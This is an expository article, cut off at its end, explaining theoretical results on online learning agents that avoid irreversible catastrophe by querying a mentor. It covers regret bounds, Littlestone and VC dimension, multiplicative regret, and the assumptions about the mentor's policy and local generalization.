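# Avoiding catastrophe in online learning by querying a mentor

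## Why can ordinary learning algorithms not be trusted when some errors are irreparable?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies agents that learn while they act, with no separate training period. Its standard results allow for errors and guarantee only that they become rare. A spam filter that misfiles one message, for example, can still sort the next. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu, Juan Liévano-Karim and Stuart Russell have studied what happens when some errors can't be repaired or made up for later. They call any such error a catastrophe, whatever its scale, so the term covers a wrecked delivery robot as well as a disaster for many people.

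Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor to show what he or she would do in the current situation. They prove that, in general, such an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also prove that if the mentor's behavior is learnable by ordinary online learning, and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, then the risk the agent adds and its rate of asking can both go to zero as the number of rounds grows. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents whose actions affect which situations they face next.

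### Learning in rounds

The university lecture notes *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) describe the basic setting as a game. In each round, an adversary shows the learner an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct one. The learner's loss is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. For an agent that must act, the correct label is the right action. The theory does not assume that future inputs will resemble past ones.

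Without further rules, the adversary can make every prediction wrong by waiting for it and then declaring the opposite. Theorists therefore compare the learner with a benchmark, usually the single rule that would have done best if followed throughout. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the benchmark's.

If the best rule makes 20 errors over 100 rounds and the agent makes 30, the agent's regret is 10, or 0.1 per round. If the best rule makes 2,000 errors over 10,000 rounds and the agent makes 2,100, total regret is higher, at 100, but average regret is only 0.01 per round. In both cases regret equals √T, where T is the time horizon, or number of rounds. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear. This is the usual standard of success because the agent's average performance then approaches the best rule's.

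Those hundred extra errors hardly matter if each one misfiles a single message. But if one of them wrecks the agent, the agent never reaches the later rounds in which its average was supposed to improve.

### Trial and error, and what it takes for granted

In the game above, someone reveals the right action after every round, but many agents get no such help. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards that its actions bring, the agent usually learns by trial and error. It tries every option often enough to see which brings the most reward, then favours that one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with formal regret guarantees work more or less like this, and that the guarantees hold only because the theory assumes that irreversible errors don't occur. The theory has made this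 assumption in three ways.

Some models assume that actions do not affect later inputs. In a contextual bandit, for example, the agent sees an input, picks an action and receives a payoff. The next input then comes from a random source or an adversary. Choosing a headline for each website visitor fits this model fairly well, since a dull headline for one visitor does not change who comes next. Plaut and colleagues note that work on contextual bandits adds up payoffs across rounds, which amounts to assuming that an agent can make up for any loss given enough time.

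Other models let actions have consequences but assume that the agent can always return to an earlier state. The standard model of this kind is a Markov decision process (MDP), an environment in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Theorists often assume that the agent can reach every state from every other. For example, a robot in a building without one-way doors can go back after a wrong turn and loses only time.

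The remaining option is to train the agent in episodes and reset it to its starting point after each one, as a chess program starts over after a lost game. This is a demanding requirement outside a simulation. Plaut and colleagues point out that a reset may be expensive if the agent has destroyed itself, inadequate if it has irreparably harmed someone else, and impossible if it operates beyond human supervision.

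A toy environment called Heaven or Hell shows what happens when none of these assumptions holds. The agent starts with two actions, left and right. One leads to Heaven, where the agent earns a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns 0. The agent cannot leave either one, and it has no information at the start about which action leads where. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that ends up in Hell earns 999 less than one that ends up in Heaven.

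No algorithm can do well here. Suppose two copies of the environment differ only in which action leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. The agent has the same information in both when it chooses, so it goes left with the same probability p in both. It therefore lands in Hell with probability p in one copy and 1 − p in the other, and at least one of those probabilities is 1/2 or more. In that copy, the agent's expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, which grows linearly with T. The reward signal doesn't help, because it arrives after the only choice that matters. Adding a third action, "wait", with a reward of 0 doesn't help either, because an agent that waits forever also forgoes Heaven.

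Any one of the usual assumptions would remove the problem. If actions had no effect on later inputs, a wrong choice would waste one round. If a twenty-step path led out of Hell, a wrong choice would waste about twenty rounds. If the agent returned to the start every ten rounds, it would waste one episode and then go the other way in every later one.

A mentor also solves the problem, without the assumption that Hell has an exit. The agent asks once, the mentor shows "left", the agent goes left, and its regret is zero. The problem is harder when the agent faces thousands of such choices and never sees exactly the same input twice. If it asks every time, it is as safe as its mentor but never becomes useful on its own. Plaut and colleagues want an agent that keeps its regret low while the number of its queries (requests to the mentor) stays sublinear in T, so that it asks in a smaller and smaller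 fraction of rounds. When it doesn't ask, the agent has to infer what the mentor would do from the answers it already has.

### What makes a policy learnable

Whether the agent can work that out depends on how complicated the mentor's behaviour might be. For example, a robot might meet a stream every day and have to either wade across or walk to a bridge. The input is the depth of the water, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy assigns an action to every input, and a policy class is the set of policies that the agent assumes includes the mentor's. Here the class might contain every rule of the form "take the bridge if the depth is at least *a*, and otherwise wade", with one rule for each cutoff *a* between 0 and 1. These rules are called thresholds.

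If there were only eight possible cutoffs and one of them were always right, learning would be easy. Sutherland and Hu describe an algorithm called Halving, which keeps a list of the policies that agree with every answer so far and follows their majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the list drops out, so the robot makes at most log₂ 8 = 3 errors however long it runs. A robot that followed any policy still on the list might make seven. With infinitely many cutoffs, this argument gives no bound, so theorists need another way to measure the size of a class.

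The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a policy class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if its policies can produce every possible assignment of two actions to the inputs in that set. Thresholds shatter a single depth such as 0.5, because a cutoff of 0.3 sends the robot to the bridge and a cutoff of 0.7 has it wade. They cannot shatter a pair of depths, because no threshold has the robot use the bridge in the shallower water and wade in the deeper. The VC dimension of thresholds is therefore 1, although the class is infinite.

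When inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, an agent can learn any class of finite VC dimension. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, treat this classical result as one end of a range. At the other end, an adversary chooses the inputs without restriction, and finite VC dimension is no longer enough to guarantee learning.

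The relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. It is the number of errors that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. The formal definition uses a binary tree with an input at each node. The adversary shows the learner the input at the root, waits for an action, declares the other action correct, and moves down the branch for the declared action. It can continue only while some policy in the class agrees with all its declarations. A class shatters a tree if such a policy exists for every path from root to leaf, and the Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters. Sutherland and Hu prove that the adversary can always force this many errors, and that a refined version of Halving never makes more.

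Some infinite classes have a small Littlestone dimension. Suppose the mentor wades at all but *k* exact depths. The robot can wade by default and remember each exception after the mentor corrects it, so it makes at most *k* errors. Blanchard and Kpotufe give *k* as the dimension of this class.

For thresholds the dimension is infinite, because the adversary can make the robot err in every round. Suppose the adversary first shows a depth of 0.5 and the robot takes the bridge. The adversary declares that wading was right, so the cutoff must lie above 0.5. It then shows 0.75, the midpoint of the remaining interval. If the robot wades, the adversary declares that the bridge was right, so the cutoff must lie between 0.5 and 0.75, and the next depth is 0.625. The robot is wrong every time, yet some cutoff always fits all of the adversary's answers. Since every interval has a midpoint, the game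 can continue forever. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) presents the same construction as a tree, with the midpoint of the whole interval at the root and the midpoints of its two halves below.

Thresholds are among the simplest infinite classes, yet they are unlearnable against an unrestricted adversary. Blanchard and Kpotufe call the classes with finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived".

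But to use the midpoint strategy, the adversary must place inputs very precisely. After ten errors, its next input has to fall inside an interval 1/1024 as wide as the original, because anywhere else all the remaining cutoffs agree and the robot knows what to do. Theorists can rule out such precision by requiring inputs to be σ-smooth, where σ is a number between 0 and 1. In each round, the adversary picks a distribution, and nature draws the input from it. Under this distribution, the probability of any set of inputs can be at most 1/σ times its probability under a fixed baseline distribution. If the baseline is uniform and σ is 0.1, the chance of hitting the interval is at most 10/1024, or about 1%. When σ equals 1, the inputs come from the baseline, and as σ approaches 0, the adversary can again choose inputs almost freely. For any fixed σ above 0, finite VC dimension is again enough for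 learning.

Smoothness is only one workable restriction. Blanchard and Kpotufe ask which limits on the adversary's distributions permit sublinear regret in general. Their answer depends on disagreement regions, the sets of inputs on which two policies in the class choose different actions. For two thresholds, this region is the interval between their cutoffs. If the class has finite VC dimension and the adversary must fix its distributions in advance, sublinear regret is possible exactly when, for every ε > 0, there is a limit to the depth of the trees the adversary can build from disagreement regions that each have probability at least ε under some permitted distribution. Without such a limit, the adversary can use the midpoint strategy.

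### Hedge

Halving needs a finite class, and it also discards a policy after a single error, so it may discard every policy if none is perfect. A natural fix is to follow the policy with the lowest total loss so far. *Introduction to Online Learning* (Kandasamy, Zamir and Rathi, 2024) shows that this can fail badly with only two policies. In round 1 they lose 0.5 and 0. From then on, the first policy loses 1 in every odd round and the second loses 1 in every even round, so the policy with the lower total is always the next to lose. After 100 rounds, an agent that follows the leader has lost at least 99, while the better policy has lost 49.5. No deterministic method can guarantee sublinear regret, because an adversary can predict its choices.

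The Hedge algorithm instead chooses a policy at random, favouring those with lower past losses. Each policy has weight e^(−ηL), where L is its total loss so far and the learning rate η controls how sharply the weight falls as losses grow. In each round, the agent samples a policy with probability proportional to its weight, takes the action that policy prescribes, learns the loss every policy would have incurred, and updates the weights. With η = 0.5, a policy with one past error has weight 0.61 and a policy with three has weight 0.22. If those are the only two policies, the agent follows the better one about 73% of the time.

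For K policies with losses between 0 and 1, Kandasamy and colleagues prove that Hedge with learning rate η has regret of at most (log K)/η + ηT over T rounds. The first term is large when η is small, because the agent takes a long time to settle on a good policy, and the second is large when η is large, because the agent overreacts to recent losses. Setting η = √((log K)/T) makes the terms equal and gives a bound of 2√(T log K). With 1,000 policies, the bound is about 526 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.05 per round, and about 5,257 over a million rounds, or 0.005 per round. The bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, so even a very long list adds little to it.

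Hedge still needs a finite list of policies, so for an infinite class the agent can run it on a finite list that approximates the class closely enough. Such a list exists if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, however the inputs are chosen, or if it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are σ-smooth. These are the two classical conditions for online learning. Littlestone's original analysis assumed that some policy in the class is always right. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz extended it in *Agnostic Online Learning* to the case where no policy is.

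An agent that met either condition could still make a catastrophic error, because the guarantees bound the number of errors but not the harm a single error can do. Hedge also needs to learn the right action in every round, so an agent whose only source of information is a mentor would have to query the mentor every round.

### How the results developed

Plaut, Zhu and Russell posted their first attempt at both problems as a preprint on 12 February 2024. In the version titled *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help*, inputs are points on a line and payoffs are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit on how fast an action's payoff can change as the input changes. The mentor always shows the best action. Plaut and colleagues count the segments of the line within which one action stays best, rather than using policy classes, and give an algorithm that works if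 the number of segments grows more slowly than T. They could not extend the algorithm to inputs with more than one dimension, and they explain why.

By its fourth version, dated 22 January 2025, the preprint was titled *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* and used a condition on the mentor's policy class instead of the count of segments. The final paper appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It covers inputs of any finite dimension and imperfect mentors. Its objective is the product of the payoffs, which represents the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the same algorithm also has a guarantee for the sum of the payoffs.

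The preprint and the ICML paper left open whether regret and the number of queries can both be sublinear in an MDP where some actions are irreversible and the agent gets only one attempt. Plaut and colleagues, now including Liévano-Karim, proved in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) in 2026 that both can be, under the same kind of assumptions about the mentor's policy class and the similarity of states. They suggest that this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward while needing less and less help in an unknown, unbounded, high-stakes environment that is never reset.

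## How is the chance of catastrophe turned into an objective?

Plaut and colleagues model the agent's task as a game of T rounds, where the agent knows T in advance. Each round t has four steps:

1. The agent observes an input x_t.
2. It either picks an action y_t from a finite set or queries the mentor.
3. If it queries, the mentor shows what he or she would do on x_t, and the agent does the same.
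4. The round produces a payoff between 0 and 1, which the agent does not see.

The mentor follows a fixed policy π^m, which need not be the safest possible. An adversary may choose each input based on everything that has happened so far, though in one version of the model the inputs must be σ-smooth. The payoff functions can also change from round to round.

For the robot at the stream, the mentor might be an experienced operator. When the robot queries, it takes the same risk the operator would that day, so a query never adds danger. It only takes up the operator's time, which the model counts separately. Plaut and colleagues say it is unclear how to weigh risk against queries, which combining them into a single score would require.

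### Payoffs as chances of survival

The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe in round t by taking action y_t on input x_t, given that no catastrophe has happened before. The product

μ_1(x_1, y_1) × μ_2(x_2, y_2) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

is then the probability that the agent gets through all T rounds.

This follows from the chain rule of probability. The chance of surviving rounds 1 and 2 is the chance of surviving round 1 times the chance of surviving round 2 given survival in round 1, and so on for later rounds. The rounds don't have to be independent, because each factor is conditional on surviving the earlier rounds.

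Suppose the robot's bridge has a 10% chance of being rotten, and that a rotten bridge gives way with probability 1/2 at each crossing. The first crossing has a payoff of 0.95. The robot survives two crossings with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925. A bridge that has held once is more likely to be sound, so the second crossing has a higher payoff, 0.925/0.95 or about 0.974. The product of the two payoffs is 0.925, the chance of surviving both crossings. If the crossings were independent, that chance would be 0.95², or about 0.903.

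The model represents catastrophes only through their probabilities, and the game always runs for T rounds. The agent's behavior after a catastrophe doesn't matter, because each payoff is defined on the assumption that none has happened yet.

### Why the agent never sees a payoff

In most online learning, the agent finds out its payoff after each round. Here the payoff is a probability, which the robot can't observe. It only sees whether it reached the other bank. If wading carries a 1% risk, the robot still has a 37% chance of crossing safely 100 times in a row, so 100 safe crossings are little evidence of whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late. Plaut and colleagues accept that an agent might sometimes notice a close call, but they consider it unrealistic for the agent to observe the exact probability.

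The agent can therefore learn about safety only from the mentor's answers. This limits what it can learn, but also makes the guarantees broader. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, it takes the same actions with the same probabilities for a given mentor and source of inputs, whatever the payoff functions are. Plaut and colleagues point out that one could run the agent for T rounds, choose the payoff functions afterwards, and still rely on the same bounds.

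The payoff functions must satisfy local generalization, the assumption that the mentor's action for a similar input is nearly as safe as the mentor's action for the current one. If two engineers disagree about how dangerous it is for the robot to wade at a depth of 0.4, the guarantee holds under either estimate, as long as both estimates satisfy this assumption.

### Two kinds of regret

To compare the agent with the mentor, let a_t be the mentor's payoff in round t, μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)), and let b_t be the agent's payoff, μ_t(x_t, y_t). Both are payoffs on the input that the agent faced, even if the mentor acting alone would never have ended up there. Additive regret is the difference between the sums:

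R_add = (a_1 + … + a_T) − (b_1 + … + b_T)

Multiplicative regret is the difference between the logarithms of the products:

R_mult = log(a_1 × … × a_T) − log(b_1 × … × b_T)

A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the agent's survival probability is e^(−R_mult) times the mentor's. The agent is 99% as likely to survive as the mentor if R_mult is 0.01, and 37% as likely if it is 1. Both kinds of regret can be negative, because an agent may do better than an imperfect mentor.

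With a perfectly safe mentor, additive regret is the sum of the agent's risks over all rounds, and the overall probability of catastrophe can't exceed that sum. Plaut and colleagues also interpret additive regret as the total irreversible damage. This interpretation suits many separate harms, such as parcels that a delivery robot breaks, better than it suits a single disaster.

The agent's choices and the inputs may both be random, so the guarantees bound expected regret. They cover the worst case over all mentor policies and payoff functions that meet the assumptions. If expected multiplicative regret is 0.01, the ratio of the agent's survival probability to the mentor's is on average at least e^(−0.01), or about 99%.

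In an earlier version of the ICML paper, Plaut and colleagues used a simpler objective, subtracting the agent's survival probability from the mentor's without taking logarithms. They noted there that if the mentor is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, the difference is close to zero whatever the agent does. For example, a mentor who runs a 0.1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds survives with probability 0.000045, and an agent that runs a 1% risk in each round survives with probability about 2 × 10^(−44). The difference is only 0.000045, which looks like near-perfect performance even though the agent takes ten times the mentor's risk in each round. Multiplicative regret, which uses logarithms, is about 90. In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues give a more modest reason for the logarithms, namely consistency with earlier work.

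The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so multiplicative regret is infinite if the agent's payoff is 0 in even one round while the mentor's payoffs are all positive. The ICML paper therefore assumes that the mentor's payoff never falls below some positive number μ_0^m. The agent's payoffs need no separate lower bound, because the algorithm keeps each of them close to the mentor's. For large enough T, they are all at least μ_0^m/2. The JMLR paper instead assumes that every possible payoff is at least some positive number μ_0, which excludes any action that is certain to be fatal. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption slightly restrictive. Additive regret needs no lower bound in either paper.

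### How the two are linked

Sums are easier to analyze than products, so it helps to have a way of turning a bound on additive regret into one on multiplicative regret. The starting point is that log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Setting x = a/b gives

log a − log b ≤ (a − b)/b

Summing this over all rounds shows that R_mult is at most the sum of (a_t − b_t)/b_t. If the mentor does at least as well as the agent in every round, no term is negative, so replacing each denominator b_t with the agent's lowest payoff, b_min, cannot decrease the sum. This gives R_mult ≤ R_add/b_min.

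The other direction uses the inequality log x ≥ 1 − 1/x, which gives log a − log b ≥ (a − b)/a. Since a is at most 1, the right-hand side is at least a − b whenever the mentor does at least as well as the agent. Together, the two directions give

R_add ≤ R_mult ≤ R_add/b_min

If payoffs stay above some fixed positive number, additive regret goes to zero exactly when multiplicative regret does. For example, if the agent's payoff never falls below 0.9, an additive regret of 0.01 means a multiplicative regret between 0.01 and about 0.011.

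Lemma A.1 of the ICML paper contains both inequalities, but only the first includes the condition that the mentor does at least as well as the agent in every round. The second fails without that condition. Suppose the mentor's payoffs are 0.6 and 0.9 and the agent's are 0.5 and 1. The sums are equal, so additive regret is 0, and the second inequality would make multiplicative regret at most 0. But the products are 0.54 and 0.5, so multiplicative regret is log 1.08, or about 0.077.

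The theorems still hold despite this slip. The agent's payoff can differ from the mentor's only in rounds where the agent makes a mistake, meaning it acts differently from the mentor, and the proof bounds how much any single mistake can reduce the agent's payoff. We can therefore apply log a − log b ≤ (a − b)/b to each mistake separately and add up the resulting bounds, even if the agent sometimes does better than the mentor. The proof in the JMLR paper works this way and does not use the lemma.

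### Why total regret has to go to zero

Suppose the robot runs for T = 1,000,000 rounds with a risk of 0.001 in each, while its mentor is perfectly safe. Its additive regret is 1,000, or √T, which is good by the usual standard of online learning because the robot loses only 0.001 per round. But its chance of surviving all the rounds is 0.999^1,000,000, or about e^(−1000), which is effectively zero.

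A longer run makes this worse. With regret of √T over 100,000,000 rounds, average regret falls to 0.0001, but the chance of survival falls to about e^(−10,000). A total regret of 0.01 over the original million rounds would lower the robot's chance of survival by only about one percentage point.

This is why Plaut and colleagues ask for subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as T grows. The table gives the agent's survival probability as a fraction of the mentor's for four ways multiplicative regret might depend on T.

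| Multiplicative regret | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T | e^(−100) | e^(−1,000) | e^(−10,000) |
| log T | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| T^(−1/4) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

All four are sublinear, but only the last is subconstant.

Plaut and colleagues explain that total regret goes to zero as the time horizon T grows, not as the current round t advances. Within a run, the running total never falls, because with a perfect mentor no round can have negative regret. But the agent chooses its settings according to T, and it is more cautious from the first round when T is larger.

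Suppose an agent with a horizon of 1,000 rounds makes 10 mistakes that each add 0.01 to its regret, for a total of 0.1. An agent with a horizon of 1,000,000 rounds asks for help in some situations that the first agent would have treated as familiar. It makes 100 mistakes, but each adds only 0.0001, so its total regret is 0.01.

The agent therefore has to know T. Theorists often remove this requirement with a doubling trick, in which the agent plans for 1,000 rounds and, if the run continues, starts afresh with a plan for 2,000, then 4,000, and so on. Plaut and colleagues remark that such tricks would work here too. They work for sublinear regret, but they can't make total regret go to zero, because regret from the first 1,000 rounds stays in the total. If regret falls with the length of the plan at the rate in the example above, the first plan contributes 0.1, the second 0.079 and the third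 0.063, and the total approaches about 0.48. A longer first plan would lower that figure, but the agent would have to choose its length at the start.

### Earlier work on products of payoffs

Barman, Khan and colleagues multiplied payoffs before Plaut and colleagues did, for the sake of fairness, in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022). In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses among k options with unknown average rewards. In a clinical trial, the options are drugs and each round is a new patient. The average reward can be high even if the first patients are treated terribly, so Barman and colleagues score the agent by the geometric mean of the patients' expected rewards, which for T patients is the T-th root of the product. They measure how far this falls short of the best drug's average reward, and their algorithm keeps the shortfall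 to the order of √(k log T / T).

That shortfall goes to zero, but the T-th root makes it a per-round average. A geometric mean of 0.999 is only 0.001 short of perfect, yet over a million rounds it corresponds to the survival probability of e^(−1000) in the example above. Plaut and colleagues also note that the bound, when read as a result about catastrophe, sends the average risk to zero but not the total.

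Barman and colleagues considered taking logarithms so that they could use known results about sums, but found two obstacles. The logarithm of a reward near zero can be arbitrarily large in magnitude, and a bound on the difference between two logarithms limits only the ratio of the rewards. The floor on the mentor's payoffs removes the first obstacle. The second is not a problem for survival probabilities, because their ratio is what one wants to limit.

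They also take expectations before multiplying, which can hide a catastrophe. Suppose an agent picks one of 100 rounds at random, takes a certainly fatal action in that round, and takes safe actions in the rest. Its expected payoff is 0.99 in every round, so the geometric mean of its expected payoffs is also 0.99, although every run ends in catastrophe. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) instead multiplies the payoffs within each run and then takes the expectation. Plaut and colleagues also compute regret within each run before taking the expectation.

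Ghosh proves that a positive floor on every option's average reward is then necessary. Without that floor, an algorithm that tries every option may try one whose average reward is zero, which makes the whole product zero. An agent with a mentor does not have to try every option, so a floor on the mentor's payoffs can be enough.

Research on investment uses logarithms of products without taking a root. In online portfolio selection, an investor divides wealth among several stocks each day, and the day's return multiplies that wealth. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) explains that regret in this setting is the logarithm of the ratio of the final wealth from the best fixed division, chosen in hindsight, to the investor's own final wealth. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) cites Thomas Cover and Erik Ordentlich's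 result that, with two stocks, Cover's "universal portfolio" method has regret of at most log(n + 1)/2 + log 2 after n days.

After a million days, this bound is about 7.6, so the investor has at least 1/2,000 of the benchmark's wealth. That may be good enough for an investor, because both fortunes have grown at almost the same daily rate. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026), which uses Cover's method for experiments, likewise needs only sublinear regret. But an agent with 1/2,000 of its mentor's chance of survival would be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. A better investment algorithm would not close the gap, since regret of order N log T for N stocks is optimal according to *Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* (Luo, Wei and Zheng, 2018). The agent also learns only from the mentor's answers, whereas the investor sees every stock's return at the end of each day.

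## What must be true of the mentor?

The agent acts without asking only if the mentor has recommended the same action for a similar past input. For this to be safe, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a class the agent knows, is almost always safe, and is available whenever the agent asks. They also assume local generalization, which links the mentor's policy to the payoffs.

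### A fixed policy from a known class

The mentor's policy has to stay fixed because the agent may reuse an answer hundreds of thousands of rounds later. Suppose the operator at the stream sends the robot to the bridge at depths of 0.5 or more, then becomes more careful and lowers the cutoff to 0.3. The robot still has old answers that recommend wading at depths near 0.4. Those depths look familiar, so it may wade without asking. Two operators with different cutoffs would cause a similar problem unless the input recorded who was on duty.

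The known policy class limits how complicated the mentor's behavior can be, but not how bad it can be. For example, the class of threshold policies includes a cutoff of 0.9, which has the robot wade through deep water, as well as a cutoff of 0.5.

If the policy class is wrong, the agent may never stop asking. Suppose the robot assumes a threshold, but the operator also uses the bridge at depths between 0.1 and 0.2, where the stones are slippery. If all depths are equally likely, a threshold at 0.5 disagrees with the operator on 10% of days, and no other threshold does better. In the middle of the slippery band, the robot has no similar past answer that recommends wading, so a robot that follows the best threshold asks on nearly all of those days, however long it runs. It remains fairly safe but never becomes self-sufficient. In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues describe knowledge of the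 policy class as a standard but limiting assumption.

### Safe enough, and there in time

Plaut and colleagues have in mind a floor on the mentor's payoffs that is close to 1, though their ICML proof works with any positive floor. The bound on multiplicative regret is inversely proportional to the floor, so lowering the floor from 1 to 0.5 doubles the bound.

A high floor still doesn't make the agent safe in absolute terms, because the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. For a mentor to have a 99% chance of getting through a million rounds without catastrophe, the average risk per round must be about one in a hundred million. Few human experts could show that they are that reliable. Over 1,000 rounds, a risk of one in a hundred thousand per round is enough for the same 99% chance.

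The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, since an answer afterwards may be too late. The formal model has no delay between question and answer, but in the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut acknowledges that people may respond too slowly and suggests that an agent could do nothing, or follow some safe fallback, until help arrives.

### Local generalization

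The remaining assumption is that there is a number L > 0 such that, for every round t and every pair of inputs x and x',

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x'))| ≤ L‖x − x'‖

Here x is the agent's current input, and x' is another input, such as one from a past query. The first term is the payoff on x of the mentor's action for x, and the second is the payoff on x of the mentor's action for x'. The left-hand side is therefore the change in safety when the agent takes the mentor's action for x' instead of the one for x. On the right, ‖x − x'‖ is the distance between the inputs, and L is the most that safety can change per unit of distance.

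For example, if L is 0.02 and the robot at a depth of 0.40 follows advice for a depth of 0.45, its chance of a safe crossing falls by at most 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The absolute value also limits how much the advice can help, but the regret bound in the ICML paper uses only the limit on harm.

Plaut and colleagues defend the local generalization assumption on the grounds that transferring knowledge between similar situations seems fundamental to intelligence and has been studied extensively by psychologists and education researchers. This supports the general idea, but not the specific requirement that the possible harm shrink in proportion to distance. Some assumption of this kind is still needed, because Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, an agent that asks in a vanishing fraction of rounds can't avoid catastrophe in general, even if the policy class has finite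 VC dimension and the inputs are σ-smooth.

### Where the mentor switches actions

The assumption matters only when the mentor takes different actions on x and x', because if the actions are the same, the left-hand side is zero and the inequality holds automatically.

Suppose the mentor wades at depth x and takes the bridge at depth x'. Local generalization then gives

|μ_t(x, wade) − μ_t(x, bridge)| ≤ L‖x − x'‖

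If the two depths are very close, wading and the bridge must be almost equally safe at x and, by symmetry, at x'. With two actions, the assumption means only that, on any input, the difference in safety between the actions is at most L times the distance to the nearest input on which the mentor acts differently.

Suppose the bridge has a payoff of 0.99 at every depth and wading has a payoff of 1 − 0.02 × depth. The two payoffs are equal at a depth of 0.5, where the operator switches. At a depth of 0.6, wading has a payoff of 0.988, so the difference is 0.002, or 0.02 times the distance to the cutoff. The same calculation works at every depth, so local generalization holds with L = 0.02.

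It would still hold if wading abruptly became more dangerous well away from the cutoff. Suppose a strong current lowers the payoff of wading by a further 0.2 at depths of 0.8 and above. At 0.8, the payoffs of the two actions differ by 0.206 and the cutoff is 0.3 away, so L = 0.7 is large enough.

But suppose the operator misjudges the risks and switches at a depth of 0.3, where wading has a payoff of 0.994 and the bridge only 0.99. Two depths on either side of 0.3 can be arbitrarily close, yet the payoffs of wading and the bridge still differ by about 0.004, so no value of L works. An operator who always took the bridge would satisfy the assumption because they never switch, even though wading is safer in shallow water.

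The mentor need not be optimal, but local generalization restricts how it can be imperfect. The mentor can choose the more dangerous action every time, but it cannot switch actions at a point where one is clearly safer than the other. People who follow round-number rules, such as "use the bridge above half a metre", could easily violate this condition.

How much this matters depends on the number of mistakes. In both papers, the agent asks when the nearest relevant past query is farther away than a familiarity threshold. With n input coordinates and T rounds, the threshold is T^(−2/(2n+1)) in the ICML paper and T^(−1/(n+1)) in the JMLR paper. With one coordinate and a million rounds, the thresholds are 0.0001 and 0.001. If the operator switches at 0.5 and L is 0.02, a mistake under the ICML threshold adds at most 0.000002 to the agent's regret. If the operator switches at 0.3, a mistake just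 below the cutoff adds about 0.004, and a smaller threshold doesn't reduce that. A hundred such mistakes would add about 0.4.

Local generalization must also hold in every round. Payoffs may change over time, but the mentor's policy must stay fixed, so the two actions must remain almost equally safe at the cutoff. If a flood weakens the bridge, a robot that observes only depth can no longer rely on local generalization. If the input also includes the bridge's condition, the operator's policy can depend on it, and local generalization may hold again. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation, and suggest relaxing this in future work.

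With more than two actions, the assumption doesn't limit how dangerous an action can be if the mentor never takes it. The algorithm in the JMLR paper avoids such actions because, when it doesn't ask the mentor, it takes only actions the mentor has already shown on a nearby input.

### The relation to Lipschitz continuity

The 2024 preprint relied on a more common assumption, Lipschitz continuity. In symbols, it requires that for every action y,

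|μ(x, y) − μ(x', y)| ≤ L‖x − x'‖

Lipschitz continuity compares the payoffs of one action on two inputs, while local generalization compares the payoffs of two actions on one input. Plaut and colleagues prove that if payoffs are Lipschitz continuous with constant L and the mentor always takes the safest action, local generalization holds with constant 2L.

For the proof, let a be the mentor's action on x, b the mentor's action on x', and D the distance between x and x'. The agent faces x and considers taking b.

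1. By Lipschitz continuity, b is nearly as safe on x as on x': μ(x, b) ≥ μ(x', b) − LD.
2. The mentor chose b on x', so b is at least as safe there as a: μ(x', b) ≥ μ(x', a).
3. By Lipschitz continuity again, a is nearly as safe on x' as on x: μ(x', a) ≥ μ(x, a) − LD.

Together, these give μ(x, b) ≥ μ(x, a) − 2LD. Since a is the safest action on x, μ(x, b) can't exceed μ(x, a). So μ(x, a) − μ(x, b) lies between 0 and 2LD, which is local generalization with constant 2L.

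The factor of 2 is necessary in general. If one action becomes safer at rate L as the input changes while the other becomes more dangerous at the same rate, the difference between them grows at rate 2L.

Only step 2 uses the mentor's optimality on x'. If the mentor's action can fall short of the safest by up to η, that step adds η, and the difference can be as large as 2LD + η. The operator who switches at 0.3 is an example, with η = 0.004. The extra term doesn't shrink as the distance does, so a slightly imperfect mentor only nearly satisfies local generalization.

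Local generalization can hold even when payoffs are not Lipschitz continuous. For example, the strong current at 0.8 makes the payoff of wading jump, yet local generalization still holds. It also holds when a storm makes every action equally dangerous, because the storm leaves the differences between actions unchanged.

### What counts as similar

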